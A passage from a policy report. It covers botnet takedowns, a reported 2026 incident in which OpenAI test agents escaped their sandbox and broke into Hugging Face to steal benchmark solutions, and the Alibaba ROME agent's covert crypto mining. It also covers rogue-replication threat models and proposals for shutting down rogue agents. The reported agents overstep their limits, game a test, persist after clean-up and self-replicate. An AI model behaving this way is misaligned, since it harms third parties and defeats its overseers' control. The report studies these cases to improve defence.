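Providers and backbone networks mainly targeted the command servers. By late October 2025, some of the world's largest internet providers were informally sharing lists of Aisuru's servers to block, according to KrebsOnSecurity. When Lumen null-routed Aisuru's servers, the botnet's controllers recovered quickly, partly because of its design. According to Cloudflare, the malware looked up a domain name whose record contained the current servers' addresses in disguised form, so the controllers could move the whole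 botnet by editing that record. Cloudflare acted against the domain names it had identified, which is harder to get around than blocking addresses one by one.

Dobbins wrote in October 2025 that some network operators had installed systems to suppress outbound attacks but many had not. Charter told KrebsOnSecurity that it monitored inbound and outbound attacks and took action where possible. It also mentioned the security software it offers customers and encouraged them to buy trusted devices.

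Nobody in the NANOG thread described disconnecting a household because of Aisuru or Kimwolf. Ramasubramanian recommended it, and Beckman conceded it was allowed. Some providers may have done it quietly, as had several of those Van Eeten and Bauer interviewed. But if quarantine had become a common response, someone would probably have mentioned it when a small provider asked for help.

### The takedown of March 2026

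On 19 March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted to disrupt Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reported more than three million infected devices, including hundreds of thousands in the United States. Investigators seized domain names, virtual servers and other equipment, while police in Canada and Germany targeted people suspected of running the botnets. According to court documents, Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid 90,000, Kimwolf 25,000 and Mossad 1,000.

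Akamai, which protects websites and helped with the operation, said it had been working since late 2025 to disrupt command servers. It estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf included between one and four million devices.

The department thanked about twenty companies and organisations, including Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare, DigitalOcean, Google and Lumen. The list does not include AT&T, Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile or Verizon, the American providers that Ferguson found were among the main sources of attack traffic, though they may have helped without public credit. The companies on the list mostly supply data, hosting or backbone connections, and can act against a command server without disconnecting a household.

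In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, and he faces charges in Canada and the United States (KrebsOnSecurity).

### Infections and attacks by late 2026

The Justice Department didn't say how many devices anyone had cleaned, and later reports don't give the number of Aisuru and Kimwolf infections that remain. The evidence on attacks is mixed. In June, CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported an assessment by StormWall, a company that sells protection against attacks, that the takedown had not improved the DDoS situation in Russia. In September, Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reported that police action had helped to reduce the number of attacks, but that they had become more intense, which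 she linked to very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers. If both reports are right, the takedown may have lowered the worldwide total without helping every country.

Kimwolf's developers had prepared for the loss of their servers. CyberScoop reported in August that the botnet was running code that fetches its orders from the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger with copies on thousands of computers. Police therefore can't order a single company to delete an entry. Davila, Navarrete and Santos (2026) published their analysis of the new version on 11 August, but their team at Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42, had found it on 3 February, six weeks before the March seizures. According to the team, the developers had added one of its functions because of takedown attempts in December 2025. The code is good evidence that Kimwolf could survive a seizure, but weaker evidence of how many devices it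 still controlled by August.

Other botnets kept recruiting similar devices, among them XCPE, which Google acted against in November. In August, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described another descendant of Mirai, which turns devices at the edge of a network into lasting proxies.

A much smaller botnet, FlyLegit, had about 2,015 active machines in mainland China in early September and was still growing, according to IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026). It infects machines through weak passwords and known flaws, including a 2018 flaw in home routers. Its operators replace about five command servers a month, most of them in Germany and the Netherlands. Unlike the Mirai infections among KPN's customers, FlyLegit survives a restart.

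## AI agents that entered other companies' systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. Botnets like Kimwolf, by contrast, carry out a criminal's orders. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published detailed accounts showing who noticed the agents, who stopped them and how long each step took.

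### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but could install software through an internal package server that was connected. They reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that server, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

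In a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that OpenAI's agents broke into its systems to cheat on a test by stealing the solutions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package server.

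On the way to Hugging Face, the agents took over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and used it to relay their traffic. They also stored data in someone's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They then used login credentials that users had accidentally published, along with flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, to run their own code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that handle uploaded data.

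A script on those workers fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. The agents had in effect built a small botnet that used the victim's website as its command server. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several server clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the tests.

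### Who noticed, and how long each step took

OpenAI's report is the source for most of the times below. The detail that Hugging Face had cut network access before the last action comes from a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, but the test continues |
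| 5 July | OpenAI takes the package server offline after an outage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain internet access |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from a Hugging Face worker |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
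| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a combination of signals in its security software, which uses a language model to sort alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so it probably did so on Monday 13 July and cut the agents off the same day. By then they had been extracting secrets for almost 58 hours, including the whole weekend.

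Several security tools had detected parts of the attack, according to noze, but nobody connected the warning signs in time or raised their priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. KPN's abuse desk had a similar gap at weekends, although Hugging Face was protecting its own systems rather than other people's.

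Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the incident to the police. The company didn't know whose agents they were. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. They switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. That let them reconstruct more than 17,000 actions in hours rather than days.

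OpenAI did not know that it was involved either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It learned of its involvement only after the alert on 19 July led its staff to a store of stolen credentials, some of which belonged to Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that when OpenAI asked for these to be revoked, Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

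In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That description is generous, because the internal alert concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems and came six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion into its servers.

### What OpenAI isolated and what stayed online

OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time the agents read 956 secrets from a storage service, took control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account. OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs by the next day. It also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and it initially denied the sandboxes all outgoing network access.

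Stopping the models themselves took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July. It stopped all remaining training and use of that model on 25 July and shut down an overlooked version on 29 July. It is now developing tools that can halt every test of a given type across the company, which suggests that its staff had no such tools in July.

Both companies kept these measures narrow. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect the availability of its products. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. In its disclosure, it apologised for "any disruption" but didn't mention taking the public site offline. Both companies could isolate research systems or individual servers without cutting off their customers, whereas an internet provider usually can't isolate an infected household without cutting off a customer.

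OpenAI's clean-up on 5 July failed to keep the agents out. The company removed their access, rebuilt the package server and closed the flaw that had given them control of it. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, the agents were on the internet again through other weaknesses. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Restarting a device infected with the botnet malware Mirai fails for much the same reason, because it removes the malware but not the weakness that let it in.

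The two companies supplied nearly all of this evidence, although the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its main findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an outside investigation carried out over a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. It covers what the agents did and why, so it is a weaker check on how quickly OpenAI responded.

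### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents on 27 June, when its monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. Most internet providers also leave a suspicious machine running until someone proves it dangerous.

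OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts reverses this default. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the process, which starts with software that monitors the models' written reasoning and actions.

1. When the software finds something concerning, it notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts page a responder at any hour.
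3. The responders have 30 minutes from the page to establish that the alarm is false.
4. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also building a system that would stop a test if nobody responded to the alert, and it eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to be fully automatic.

A provider that waits for two abuse feeds to name the same customer needs proof before it acts. Under OpenAI's rule, staff need proof before they may leave the agent running, so doubt leads to a pause. Which default is better depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *x* be the probability that the alarm is real, *W* the cost of pausing something harmless and *M* the harm from letting a real intrusion continue. Pausing is the cheaper choice on average when

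*x* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Suppose a needless pause costs EUR 20,000 in lost research time and a missed intrusion costs EUR 2 million. OpenAI should then pause if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 1 percent. In the earlier household example, a mistaken quarantine cost EUR 500. If leaving a nearly idle bot connected does EUR 50 of harm, the provider should quarantine it only when at least 91 percent sure that the machine is infected. These invented figures show why a rule that suits a hacking test could be bad for home connections.

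The rule is also easier for OpenAI to adopt than for most operators. OpenAI owns the computers and runs the tests, so pausing a test doesn't lead customers to cancel contracts or call a help desk. It does lose research time, and a high rate of false alarms could tempt staff to dismiss alerts too readily. OpenAI didn't give the false alarm rate in its two August accounts.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often described what they were doing in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate after the breach and says it used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of these behaviours, so a different kind of misconduct might be harder to spot.

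An earlier alert would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June. The rule might have helped more that day than the new monitoring would have in July, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real and a pause would have come two weeks before the break-in. However, the rule covers only alerts that a person or software has classed as severe, and OpenAI didn't treat the June alert as an emergency.

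### Incidents that came to light later

OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face without permission before the July intrusion. On 26 May, during unrelated research, agents found six exposed user credentials and used them to create a repository there and set up web proxies, which relayed their requests to other sites. An internal team noticed some unauthorised internet access around that time, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI described the May activity in its August report and found no evidence linking it to the July intrusion.

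OpenAI's review also found that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the July incident, and a few more during other tests. They only read data in two of the four accounts. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners, so at least some of them first heard of the intrusion from OpenAI.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents involving AI agents at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, agents escaped from test environments, but in others they faked results or acted against their users' wishes, so the total doesn't show how many agents entered another company's systems. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

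An earlier case involved the developer's own servers. A team at the Chinese company Alibaba built an AI agent called ROME and trained it on tasks in sandboxes. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that during training the agent diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection from a cloud server to an outside address. None of its tasks had called for either action.

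The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. The alerts kept returning, and staff identified the agent only after comparing the alert times with the training records. Cloud companies already watch for cryptocurrency mining because thieves often do it with hijacked accounts, and the same checks can evidently detect mining by an AI agent. The checks worked without anyone knowing an agent was responsible, but identifying it required the developer's own records.

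### How these cases differ from a botnet infection

On Hugging Face's servers, the agents behaved much like a botnet's controller. They took over machines, installed a script that fetched orders, and used stolen credentials to spread. According to noze, they relied on public services such as text-sharing sites and Hugging Face's datasets instead of setting up their own command server. Blocking those services entirely would have cut off many innocent users, as Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains did.

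The main difference from a botnet is that the controller, OpenAI, was a known company that wanted the attack to stop. The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so it could end their activity by stopping the tests. Nobody had to trace a criminal, seize a server abroad or persuade thousands of providers to quarantine their customers. Once the two companies had compared evidence, OpenAI also helped to reconstruct the attack and told the package server's maker about the flaws.

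A company that has been identified can also be held accountable. Schneier on Security asks why the US authorities haven't charged OpenAI under the federal hacking law, and compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped. A prosecutor might struggle to prove intent, because OpenAI didn't mean its models to attack anyone. Even so, the victims know which company to sue, and it has enough money to pay damages.

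OpenAI's report doesn't describe Modal or Organization 1, which hosted the agents' relay and storage, noticing the misuse or suspending an account. Modal said that the agents had compromised only one customer's application and had not breached its platform or the isolation between its customers. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a cloud company would notice an AI agent among its customers, or how quickly it would act against one.

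In all of these cases, the developers, OpenAI and the ROME team, controlled both the models and the computers they ran on, so they could shut them down once they understood what was happening. If an agent paid for or hijacked its own compute, its developer would lose that option, and the operators of the machines it ran on would have to decide whether to disconnect it.

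## Shutting down a rogue AI agent on rented or hijacked computers

Hosting and cloud companies would be mainly responsible for stopping an agent on rented or hijacked computers, and their record with botnets and abusive customers is mixed. None of the 2026 incidents reached that point, so the evidence comes from tests, exercises and how operators have handled other threats.

### METR's scenario of agents that multiply

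METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described such agents in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. Its scenario has roughly four steps.

1. A model gets out of its developer's control. For example, a thief steals its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and agents built on it end up with nobody directing them.
2. The agents earn money, perhaps through email fraud.
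3. They spend it on processors and run more copies of themselves.
4. They spread the copies over many separate sites, so that finding one doesn't lead investigators to the rest.

METR saw no decisive barrier to a population of rogue AI agents growing very large, and doubted that the authorities could shut it down once it had dispersed. The history of botnets gives that doubt some support. Sality lasted 23 years, and Kimwolf once grew back to two million devices within days. But these botnets ran on ordinary computers and cheap devices whose owners rarely noticed the infection, while a capable AI model needs far more expensive hardware.

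Agents have become better at the copying step since then. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had agents hack remote computers and copy themselves onto them. The best models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*. These rates measure success at a set task, not how often an agent at large would find a machine it could break into that was also powerful enough to run it.

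In 2026 METR also studied whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning copies running without the company's permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says an agent might do this because training rewards agents for appearing to solve a problem by any available means, and extra compute can help. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that by early 2026 agents could start a small rogue deployment but would probably fail once somebody investigated. The agents couldn't reliably hide their traces and showed no sign of funding themselves.

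The July intrusion only partly fits that conclusion. Hugging Face stopped the agents once it noticed them, but OpenAI's first clean-up had failed to keep them out.

### Who could cut the agent off

The answer depends on where the agent gets its compute.

| | Pays its cloud bill | Runs on hijacked servers | Calls a developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut it off | Cloud company | Server's owner, or the host | Developer |
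| Who complains | Its victims, if it has any | Owner and victims | Victims, or the owner of a stolen access key |
| Who loses money | Not the cloud company | Owner, or a host that waives the bill | Key's owner, or nobody if the agent pays |
| Legal ground | Contract, or a court order | Contract and criminal law | Terms of service |

**An agent that pays its bill** is the hardest of these cases because the cloud company sees an account in good standing. The agent could persuade a person to open the account, or it could act through a company. Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American business law would even let software run a limited liability company with no human members. No general US law prohibits an AI agent from renting a server.

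The cloud company would still have grounds to act if the customer had given a false identity or used the server for fraud. If the weights were stolen, the developer could sue and ask a court to order the server shut down. Cloud contracts also commonly let the company end the service without giving a reason, though often only after weeks of notice. If the agent earned its money honestly, say by writing software, nobody might have a reason to complain.

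An agent on hijacked servers is breaking into someone else's property, so the legal grounds for shutting it down are clear. If it ran a large model there, it would tie up expensive processors, and the owner would soon notice the bill or the slowdown. Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught the ROME agent in much the same way, although the team first suspected an outside attacker. An agent would be much harder to notice if it kept only a small control script on the hijacked machine and ran its model elsewhere.

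An agent that calls a developer's model over the internet sends every request to the developer's computers. The developer can stop the agent's reasoning by closing the account or revoking the access key, without anyone first having to find or disconnect the machine that holds the rest of its software.

Revoking a rogue agent's access to its model works only if the developer notices the agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, with 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. An agent that lost its access could also try another stolen key or switch to an open-weight model, to which no developer can revoke access.

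Developers can withdraw a model quickly. In 2026 the White House used export control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic cut off all users to avoid breaking the order, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The shutdown was much broader than the order required, and the same could happen if officials told a developer to stop one agent but couldn't say which account it was using.

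### Unpaid bills and paying customers

People who discuss this problem often argue that a cloud company would quickly shut down a server nobody was paying for, but would hesitate if someone claimed that a paying customer was an escaped AI.

In the hosting experiment by Canali and colleagues, hosts acted much faster on suspected payment fraud than on abuse complaints. Late payment is different from fraud, though. Cloud companies commonly bill at the end of the month and send reminders before suspending an account, so an agent with a valid card and an empty bank account might run for weeks.

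The second half depends on how good the evidence is. The earlier threshold for pausing OpenAI's tests, *W* / (*W* + *M*), also works here, with *W* now the cost of a wrongful suspension and *M* the harm from ignoring a true allegation. To use invented figures, suppose a wrongful suspension costs the company EUR 50,000 in lost business. Ignoring a real rogue agent would cost it EUR 1 million in bad publicity and legal trouble, and the total harm to everyone would be EUR 100 million. The company's threshold is then about 5 percent, while society's is about 0.05 percent.

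An anonymous email claiming that a customer is an escaped AI probably falls below both thresholds, while a call from the model's developer, with logs that match the server's traffic, is well above both. So the argument about paying customers matters mainly for evidence that falls between these, such as an outside researcher's plausible but unconfirmed report. Even then, the company could take a less drastic step than closing the account, such as blocking the customer from renting new servers until they pass an identity check.

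Nobody appears to have tested how cloud companies respond to a report of a rogue AI agent. The hosting companies in the earlier experiments knew what a phishing page was, and some still suspended innocent customers. An abuse desk would know much less about how to recognize a rogue AI agent.

### When copies outrun removal

A simple model shows what operators would have to achieve. Let each copy of the agent make *c* new copies a day. Operators detect a share *d* of the copies, and remove detected copies at a rate of *r* a day. The number of copies grows if

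*c* > *rd*

The KPN studies provide figures for *r* and *d*. Quarantined customers had a median infection time of 26 hours, which implies a removal rate *r* of about 0.64 a day if removals happen at a steady rate. The abuse feed listed about a tenth of the infected addresses, so *d* is about 0.1 and *rd* is about 0.064. At these rates, the population grows if each copy makes another at least once every 15 days or so.

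No measured copying rate exists for an agent at large, so the rates in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed copying rate | Share operators must detect to stop growth | 100 copies after 30 days, with a tenth detected |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 30 days | 5% | 40 |
| Once in 14 days | 11% | 125 |
| Once a week | 22% | About 1,070 |
| Once a day | Over 100%, so impossible at this speed | More than the available hardware could run |

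In the last row, even perfect detection is not enough unless operators cut the median removal time to under 17 hours. In the other rows, better detection would be enough, and KPN's feed had plenty of room for improvement. Faster removal also helps, but even a hosting company that can stop a server in a minute has to detect the problem server first.

The model assumes that a copy missed today may be caught tomorrow. If some copies can never be detected, they keep multiplying however fast operators remove the others. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the attacks missed in Anthropic's monitoring test were often the same ones each time.

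Figures from home devices may be a poor guide to AI agents, and could overstate or understate how hard an agent is to stop. KPN had to wait for customers to find and unplug a camera, whereas a cloud company can stop a server itself. But many Mirai infections disappear when the device restarts, which shortened the infection times KPN measured, while an agent could save itself to disk and survive a restart. Abuse feeds also find many infected devices because the devices scan for new victims or contact a sinkhole, which an agent on a rented server does not need to do.

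A large model also takes longer to copy than Mirai, which is small enough to move almost instantly. If the model's weights fill 500 gigabytes, sending them takes a little over an hour at one gigabit a second, but more than two days on a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second.

### Why it could be easier than stopping a botnet

The same 500-gigabyte model would need at least seven data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice probably a server with eight. At an assumed $3 an hour per processor, running a copy on eight would cost $576 a day, or about $17,000 a month, whereas a camera infected with Mirai costs the botnet's controller nothing to run.

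A thousand copies of the agent would need 8,000 processors, so each copy would have to earn a good income, steal a lot of computing power or find someone to pay. Much of the world's supply of these processors belongs to a small number of cloud companies. Getting ten or twenty of those companies to search their networks is more realistic than getting thousands of internet providers to quarantine households.

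Another advantage is that an AI company whose model escaped would normally want to help stop it, whereas the people behind a botnet want it to survive. The company could revoke access, explain how the model behaves and tell cloud companies what traffic to look for. OpenAI did some of this after the July intrusion, once it knew the agents were its own.

These advantages shrink with smaller models. Some open-weight models run on one gaming computer, and the owner of a hijacked one might notice only that its fan is louder. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a "swarm" of modestly capable agents spread over cloud servers and consumer devices. None would be very dangerous alone, but together they would be hard to eradicate. One server can also run many agents from a single copy of the weights, so counting servers could greatly understate the number of agents.

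### Emergency plans and graded containment

Most proposals for dealing with a rogue agent begin with planning. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It recommends a shared definition, tracking of compute, mandatory reporting and regular exercises. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it, which fits the copying model.

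Most of these recommendations are for governments and AI developers. They suit the case where an agent calls a developer's model, but the other two cases depend on cloud companies and hosts, which would need their own instructions on whom to believe and what to switch off.

Gruetzemacher's plan is more specific about what to switch off. The response depends on how severe the incident is and whether an AI system is deliberately resisting control.

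| Class | If the AI resists control | If control fails by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of compute | Emergency controls on compute, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production | Coordinated shutdowns across countries |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic stops that are quick to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Against an AI that resists, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because copies might otherwise restart when the restrictions ended. He imagines an agent hiding pieces of its weights on home devices, with a small program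 that monitors the news for signs that the emergency is over.

All three cases in the earlier table would normally be Class 0, because closing an account or stopping a few servers requires no wider shutdown. Class 1 applies when the agent has spread so far that officials must restrict whole networks or groups of data centres.

The grading is sensible because it avoids treating every suspicious server as a threat to humanity. But the plan deliberately leaves out detection and verification, which botnet cases suggest operators struggle with most. Responders may also not know at first whether they face an accident, a criminal or an agent resisting control, and therefore which column of the table applies.

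### Shutting down the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also written for RAND, examines three extreme responses to a worldwide threat to human well-being or to the survival of governments. They are a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources.

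According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers shutting down the entire internet particularly difficult. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and no company or government can switch them all off. A partial shutdown would be easier and might slow the agent's copying, but Gruetzemacher expects copies to keep spreading.

A network shutdown would also hinder the response, because cloud companies need working networks to find and stop servers, and the developer needs those networks to share evidence. Copies of the agent already in a data centre would keep running offline as long as they had power. The shutdown would also harm innocent users far more than the No-IP seizure did.

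Gruetzemacher points out that an AI tool able to chase a rogue agent through other people's computers would probably need to be about as unrestrained as the agent itself. It would also need permission from the owners of those computers, or a law that made permission unnecessary.

### Chips that need permission to run

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence. According to Axios, the licensing authority could then cut off an AI system's compute by withholding authorisation. The technology exists in some forms, but it would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get round it, and countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

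Such chips would help most where a host refused to cooperate. A bulletproof host can ignore an abuse report, but it couldn't keep an unlicensed processor running if the mechanism worked. How quickly the chips stopped a rogue agent would depend on how often licences expired. With a 30-day licence, a rogue copy could run for up to another month unless the authority could also revoke licences early.

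However, the licence wouldn't reveal what the chip was doing. An agent renting processors from a reputable cloud company would be using licensed hardware, so someone would still have to identify the agent. The mechanism wouldn't affect the many chips already sold without it. The licensing system would also be an attractive target, because anyone who took it over could disable legitimate data centres or authorise illegitimate ones.

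### Whether US bills reach compute providers

Two bills from July 2026 contain detailed emergency powers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one of them on 23 July, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to suspend an account's access to its AI model after a serious incident. An appeal wouldn't delay the order, and disobeying it could cost the company $20 million a day. The bill covers only companies that operate a large AI model or a system containing one, offer that technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

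A company that only rents out processors doesn't fit that definition. A cloud company that also sells access to a large model might, but the power to suspend an account concerns access to that model and doesn't clearly extend to a customer running a stolen model on rented servers. But the bill tells the Secretary to update the definition of a covered company every year. A future Secretary might try to add compute providers that way, though the providers could challenge the change in court.

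*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident, including a model evading its developer's control.

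An order under the July text would also bind anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. That could include a cloud company that hosts the developer's own service. The provision fits a stolen copy poorly, because the host of that copy isn't helping the developer. So neither July text clearly empowers an official to make a compute provider cut off a customer who is running an escaped model.

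Congress had newer proposals by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The power to block a release doesn't by itself let officials close a cloud customer's account, and it comes too late once someone has stolen the model's weights.

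A kill switch for AI has support in both parties. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed one for models that "go rogue". But such proposals assume that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe, as Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objected in November. None had become law by then.

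A judge can already issue a warrant against a server used for crime, and the FBI has used warrants to remove malware from many machines at once. The 2021 executive order behind the proposed identity checks also allows the Commerce Department to restrict certain foreign customers' cloud accounts. That power would be hard to use against an agent because officials would first have to connect the account to a foreign person or country.

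### Authority, protection and compensation

A better law would name compute providers and specify what evidence justifies an order. It could also protect companies that obey in good faith from lawsuits, and compensate them for their losses if the customer turns out to be innocent. The Kill Switch bill offers neither protection nor compensation, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency section doesn't compensate anyone for lost business.

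Full compensation for wrongful suspensions would make the cloud company too quick to suspend customers. In the earlier example, a wrongful suspension cost it EUR 50,000, so it would act only if the allegation had at least a 5 percent chance of being true. If the government repaid the full amount, the company would have no financial reason to wait for any evidence, and innocent customers would suffer from unnecessary suspensions.

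Payment should therefore depend on an official order or on evidence that meets a published standard, and the customer should be compensated too. The first order should be short. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders can last 45 days, which a large AI developer could survive but a small online shop might not. Two or three days would usually give investigators time to examine the server, and they could ask a judge for longer.

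Legal protection for operators is probably less important than it looks, because there is little sign that they have paid damages in botnet cases. It would mainly keep a company's lawyers from delaying a shutdown by a day while the agent copied itself.

### Drills with the people who run the servers

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which RAND had people who might have to manage such a crisis play the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

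The participants disagreed about how to respond until they knew who was responsible. Some options were incompatible, since the United States could hardly prepare for war with China while asking for its help against a rogue AI. Isolating data centres that might be compromised was one of the few measures they thought worthwhile regardless of who was responsible. But they thought the government was poor at shutting systems down, and they had no list of what to disconnect first and no plan for working with the companies that owned the systems.

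These discussions were about an invented and very severe attack, so they can't show how likely such an attack is or how well the measures would work. The participants were current and former officials, RAND staff and other analysts. The groups invited did not include the people who would have to isolate a data centre, such as a cloud company's engineers and abuse staff.

A more useful drill would involve cloud companies directly. A developer could place harmless test agents with several that agreed to take part, then report one of the agents on a Friday evening. The organisers could record how long each company took to find the right person, what proof it required and how many test agents it missed. They could also send a false report about an ordinary customer to see whether anyone checked it. The results would provide values for *r* and *d* from cloud companies, so estimates would no longer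 have to rely on data about infected cameras in Dutch homes.
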